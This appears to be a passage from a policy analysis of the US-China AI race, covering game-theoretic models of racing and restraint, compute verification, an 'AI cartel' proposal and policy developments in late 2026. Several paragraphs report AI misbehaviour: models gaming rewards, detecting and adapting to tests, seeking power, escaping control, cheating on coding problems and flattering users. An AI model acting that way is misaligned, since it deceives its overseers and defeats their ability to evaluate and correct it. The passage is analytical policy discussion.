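Patell and Guest note that the follower may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader will get one, and whether the leader would use it to destroy its rivals' independence. If the follower puts these chances at 60, 80 and 80 percent, the combined risk is about 38 percent, and it attacks. If several modest measures lower the chance that the leader would use its advantage this way to 60 percent, the combined risk falls to about 29 percent, and the follower waits. The leader's promise of restraint may have to last only until the follower catches up or finds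 other ways to protect itself.

Some measures meant to reassure rivals could alarm them. Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but note that new rules might make rivals think such weapons were close. If the rules led the follower to see an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, rather than 60 percent, the combined risk would return to about 38 percent. The leader would do better to adopt such rules early, while rivals have no reason to take them as a sign that it is about to gain a new weapon.

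## Can rivals agree to slow the shift?

A rising state can compensate its rival during a shift in power that takes eight years, but hardly at all during one that takes a year. That is a reason to slow an AI transition. But a slower transition would also prolong the period when neither side knows how strong the other is, and some researchers think war is most likely then.

### Is slower safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She starts from the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis described in 1978. When a state arms for its own protection, its rivals cannot tell whether it plans to attack, so they arm too and may decide to strike before they fall behind. Kreps thinks such uncertainty lay behind the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because rivals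 cannot count advances in data, code and private computing clusters the way they count missiles.

Kreps defines AGI as a system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across many fields. She would like the leading states to reach it quickly while showing each other their benchmark results, training scale, and use of computing power and energy. AGI might then reduce misunderstanding further by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. Two governments that relied on similar forecasts would be less likely to surprise each other.

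This works only if states move quickly and openly at the same time. A state in a race has good reasons to hide what it has, and Kreps admits that a state could lose by opening up alone. Misunderstanding would also have to be the main cause of war, because better information does not solve the commitment problem. A follower that saw exactly how far it was about to fall would have more reason to attack. Finally, the arrival of AGI would have to end the uncertainty, but governments might start guessing about superintelligence instead. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, there is much less of the ambiguous period left to shorten.

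Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that haste is the danger. AI companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and widely sold coding systems cheated on the problems they were given. Brundage expects such haste to do far more harm once armed forces depend on AI. He worries about a preventive war, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, a loss of human control, and a "flash war" in which automated systems escalate before anyone can stop them.

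Brundage is right only if companies would spend the extra time on safety rather than on making their models more capable, the least careful developers would also slow down, and rivalry is the reason for the shorter tests. He concedes that better testing methods explain some of the change, but replies that if they explained all of it, companies would be catching more faults before release.

A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement between the two papers. If the ambiguous period carries a 2 percent chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over ten years and about 10 percent over five, so halving the period lowers the risk by about 9 percentage points. Hurrying is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of some other catastrophe by more than that. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the yearly risk of war might rise if governments had less time to interpret what they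 saw. The papers' advice on what to do now differs less than their titles suggest, since both recommend that states track each other's computing power.

### The race as a game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single choice by two countries. Each picks either a careful strategy or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has picked. Exactly one of them develops AGI, defined here as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B, the value of adopting AGI that another country developed. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c,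 the average harm from the accidents, misuse and conflict that haste makes more likely.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. One country's payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | The rival's choice | Payoff if acceleration costs 1 | Payoff if acceleration costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

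If acceleration lowers payoffs by 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although both would have had 6 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If acceleration lowers payoffs by 3, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gets 5 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to accelerate if both are careful. But if both are accelerating, neither has a reason to slow down alone, because it would get 1 instead of 3. The outcome then depends on what each expects the other to do.

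The dividing line is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the cost. That is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example. It would be lower if coming second were nearly as good as winning, or if cutting corners saved little time. If acceleration raised a country's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent instead of 75, the line would fall to 0.4, and a cost of 1 would make mutual restraint stable.

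The original model assumes both countries see the same danger, but they may well disagree. One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington rates the danger at 1 and Beijing rates it at 3. Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both were careful, but once it expects Washington to accelerate, it does best by accelerating too.

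The model also assumes that a second hurried project adds no danger beyond that of the first, so accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. If the second project instead raised the harm from 3 to 6, a country's payoff would be 0 if it joined the race and 1 if it stayed out, so it would hold back even if its rival did not. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results.

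AGI may take years to develop, so the paper also models a game in which the countries choose again each round until it arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates once. Suppose each earns 1 a round from ordinary AI progress while both are careful and 0.5 while both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns 1.5, and its careful rival earns nothing. If acceleration costs 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat keeps both careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50 percent. Above that, too few rounds are likely to remain for the threat to deter either country. An agreement would therefore be weakest just before AGI, and it would hold until then only if each country could see what the other was doing.

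Root's model of the AI race between the United States and China begins with mutual sabotage. Adding repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that do not do what people want.

### Fear of losing control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Rendall and colleagues explain why this might happen. Developers train models by rewarding good results, but a model may find an unintended way to earn the reward, and very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Recent models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some adapt their behaviour, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Almost any goal would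 also be easier for a capable system to reach if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought it at least as likely as not that AI would be seeking power by 2043.

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race: a state may lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of the system it builds. The third risk gives rivals a reason for restraint that was absent from earlier arms races, because a system beyond anyone's control would threaten the winner as much as the loser. Racing makes loss of control more likely because it draws time and researchers away from safety work and discourages rivals from doing that work together.

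Katzke and Futerman argue that this turns the race into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, two states that hold back each get a payoff of 10, and two that race each get 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The table above, where accelerating reduces a state's payoff by 3, is also a coordination problem, but there the chance would have to be more than two in three.

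A government that fears losing control of superintelligence may still build it if abstaining seems riskier. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it abstains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. An imperfect agreement could reverse that decision, as long as it cut the risk from China to below 10 percent.

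Others see the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States well ahead so that it can "cash in" part of its lead on making superintelligence safe. If China is four months behind and keeps its pace, American companies could work at half speed for eight months before China caught up. They might have longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. The extra time would help only if the leader were willing to use it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would be, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about the alignment of superintelligence.

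Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how harmful an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for a moratorium to be in each state's interest. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table applies their formulas to the case in which second place is worth nothing and a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The last two columns give the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

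| State | Chance of winning if both act alike | Pauses if its rival pauses, when the harm exceeds | Pauses even if its rival races, when the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Follower | 20% | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Two equal rivals race if the harm is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, they face a trust problem. In an unequal race, the follower is much harder to persuade than the leader, because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. If the harm is 2, the leader would join a mutual pause, but the follower would race, so both race. If the harm is 3, the leader pauses anyway and the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Making second place more attractive helps, for instance through benefit sharing. If second place were worth 0.3, the thresholds for two equal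 rivals would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

The paper argues that governments and the public are coming to see the harm as greater, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Most of the opinion data are American and are weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe. The paper also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

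Given the same payoffs, these models would mostly lead to the same conclusions. They differ in their assumptions about how much better it is to come first, how much speed helps, how likely haste is to end in disaster, and what the other government believes. The most important difference is whether the prize and the danger are connected. Abraham and colleagues treat them as separate numbers, so a government can believe in a huge prize and a small danger. Katzke and Futerman think a system powerful enough to defeat every rival would also be the hardest to control, so a bigger prize always brings a bigger danger. If they are right, the size of the prize, which is the usual reason to race, is also a reason for restraint.

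It is also unclear whether both sides are racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies that would profit from looser regulation. The United States has not always acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China is not racing, American talk of a race could give it a reason to start.

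### What an agreement would have to verify

Each side would want proof that the other was not secretly continuing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and went on developing biological weapons.

Brundage would begin with chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. But knowing where the chips are is not enough, because a company can operate a data centre in another country, and the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with each chip.

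Inspectors would therefore have to learn what the chips are doing. Brundage suggests special hardware that could certify certain facts about an AI system without revealing the rest. He also suggests that inspectors could add up all the declared uses of the chips and compare the total with the most operations the chips could have performed. The difference would be computing power nobody had accounted for, which he calls "dark compute".

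Inspectors would need a very accurate count of chips. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a country has five million chips, roughly the American total in early 2026, and each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. If inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, the other 50,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Training one model on those chips would normally require fast connections and a lot of power in a few places, which would make them easier to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case counting chips could delay a determined cheat but not stop one.

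Inspections also risk exposing secrets. METR accepted Anthropic's redactions to its report but kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An international inspectorate could work similarly, seeing a good deal and publishing only its conclusions. But Anthropic had invited METR in, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing would find it easy to give its main rival's inspectors the same access.

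Catching a violation would achieve little without a penalty. Brundage proposes making access to advanced chips and cloud computing conditional on compliance, with remote switches to turn off a violator's chips. Tariffs and embargoes could follow, with the threat of force as a last resort. Sabotage, as in MAIM, could also enforce a limit. Control over chips will give the United States and its allies less leverage over China as China makes more of its own, and China has no comparable control over American chip supplies.

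### An AI cartel

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think such problems will defeat conventional arms control. They place AI in a "dead zone" where civilian and military uses look the same and the technology runs through the whole economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, but with a technology this widespread, a close look reveals too much. Nuclear inspections reveal less, since an inspector in a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examines an AI model's code and training data may learn about a country's military weaknesses and its companies' best products.

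Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They expect a project to build it to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government programme, but the companies that lead the field today sell each new model to the public and use the income to build the next one. As long as superintelligence grows out of commercial AI, Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger.

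Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the Soviet Union and the United States deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian agencies kept launching large liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground. These choices, more than the technology, made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would deliberately make military AI just as distinct from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form people can check. Members would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

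Companies might join an agreement for commercial reasons. Chemical firms accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because the American industry could have lost $600 million a year if other members had shut it out of their markets. Timber companies sought environmental certificates because buyers paid more for certified wood. Governments are large customers for AI and could reward compliance in the same way.

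The cartel would help each side see how far the other had gone in arming itself with AI, which might prevent some mistaken attacks caused by suspicion, but it would not slow AI down. Even this benefit depends on members being able to find systems that lack the required watermark, because a state could cheat by leaving it off. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their plan works only if the first state to develop AGI does not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its rivals, and if no member can keep a secret lead for long. The cartel therefore suits a world in which AI progress is gradual and rivals stay close, and it would offer little protection against a sudden, decisive lead.

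### Where policy stood in December 2026

By late 2026, some developers of the most advanced AI wanted to slow it down. In September, Dario Amodei called for developers to coordinate on how fast they advance it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

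In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea in December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. One drawback he sees is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. He also says developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

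Meanwhile, the companies kept speeding up. Amid calls for a slowdown, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace (AP, 2026). Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated. Until they do, each company faces the same choice as the countries in the prisoner's dilemma, and one that slows down alone mostly just falls behind.

The US government has asked AI companies to accept more checks but has not asked them to slow down. On 29 September President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum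 standards for internal controls are due a month later. An international agreement would need auditors of this kind, so the Accord could help prepare for one even though it doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

Trump's statements have shifted. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". By early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His condition about China would allow the United States to slow down if China did too, and perhaps to slow down briefly on its own, giving up part of its lead.

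Chinese official publications have begun to describe the dangers of AI in stronger terms. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is some evidence that people in the Party see serious risks in acceleration. But it doesn't commit China to slowing down, and a follower would have reason to stress the danger even if it only wanted the leader to wait.

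The two governments have at least begun to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to set up a channel on AI safety. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, they also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said the two leaders agreed to use the American term.

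The channel is for AI incidents. If an AI system broke into a Chinese power company during an American test, Washington could use the channel to explain that the break-in was not an attack. Brundage notes that the nuclear powers set up their hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, so having one before the first AI crisis is progress. He also warns that a hotline may be too slow for a conflict between automated systems, and it cannot show whether either side is keeping a promise to slow down.

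Some cooperation does not require verification. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or mistakenly fired Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want states to share methods of keeping AI under control for the same reason, and to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. A state could do much of this without waiting for its rival to agree. But a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army, so governments would have to decide which methods are safe to share.
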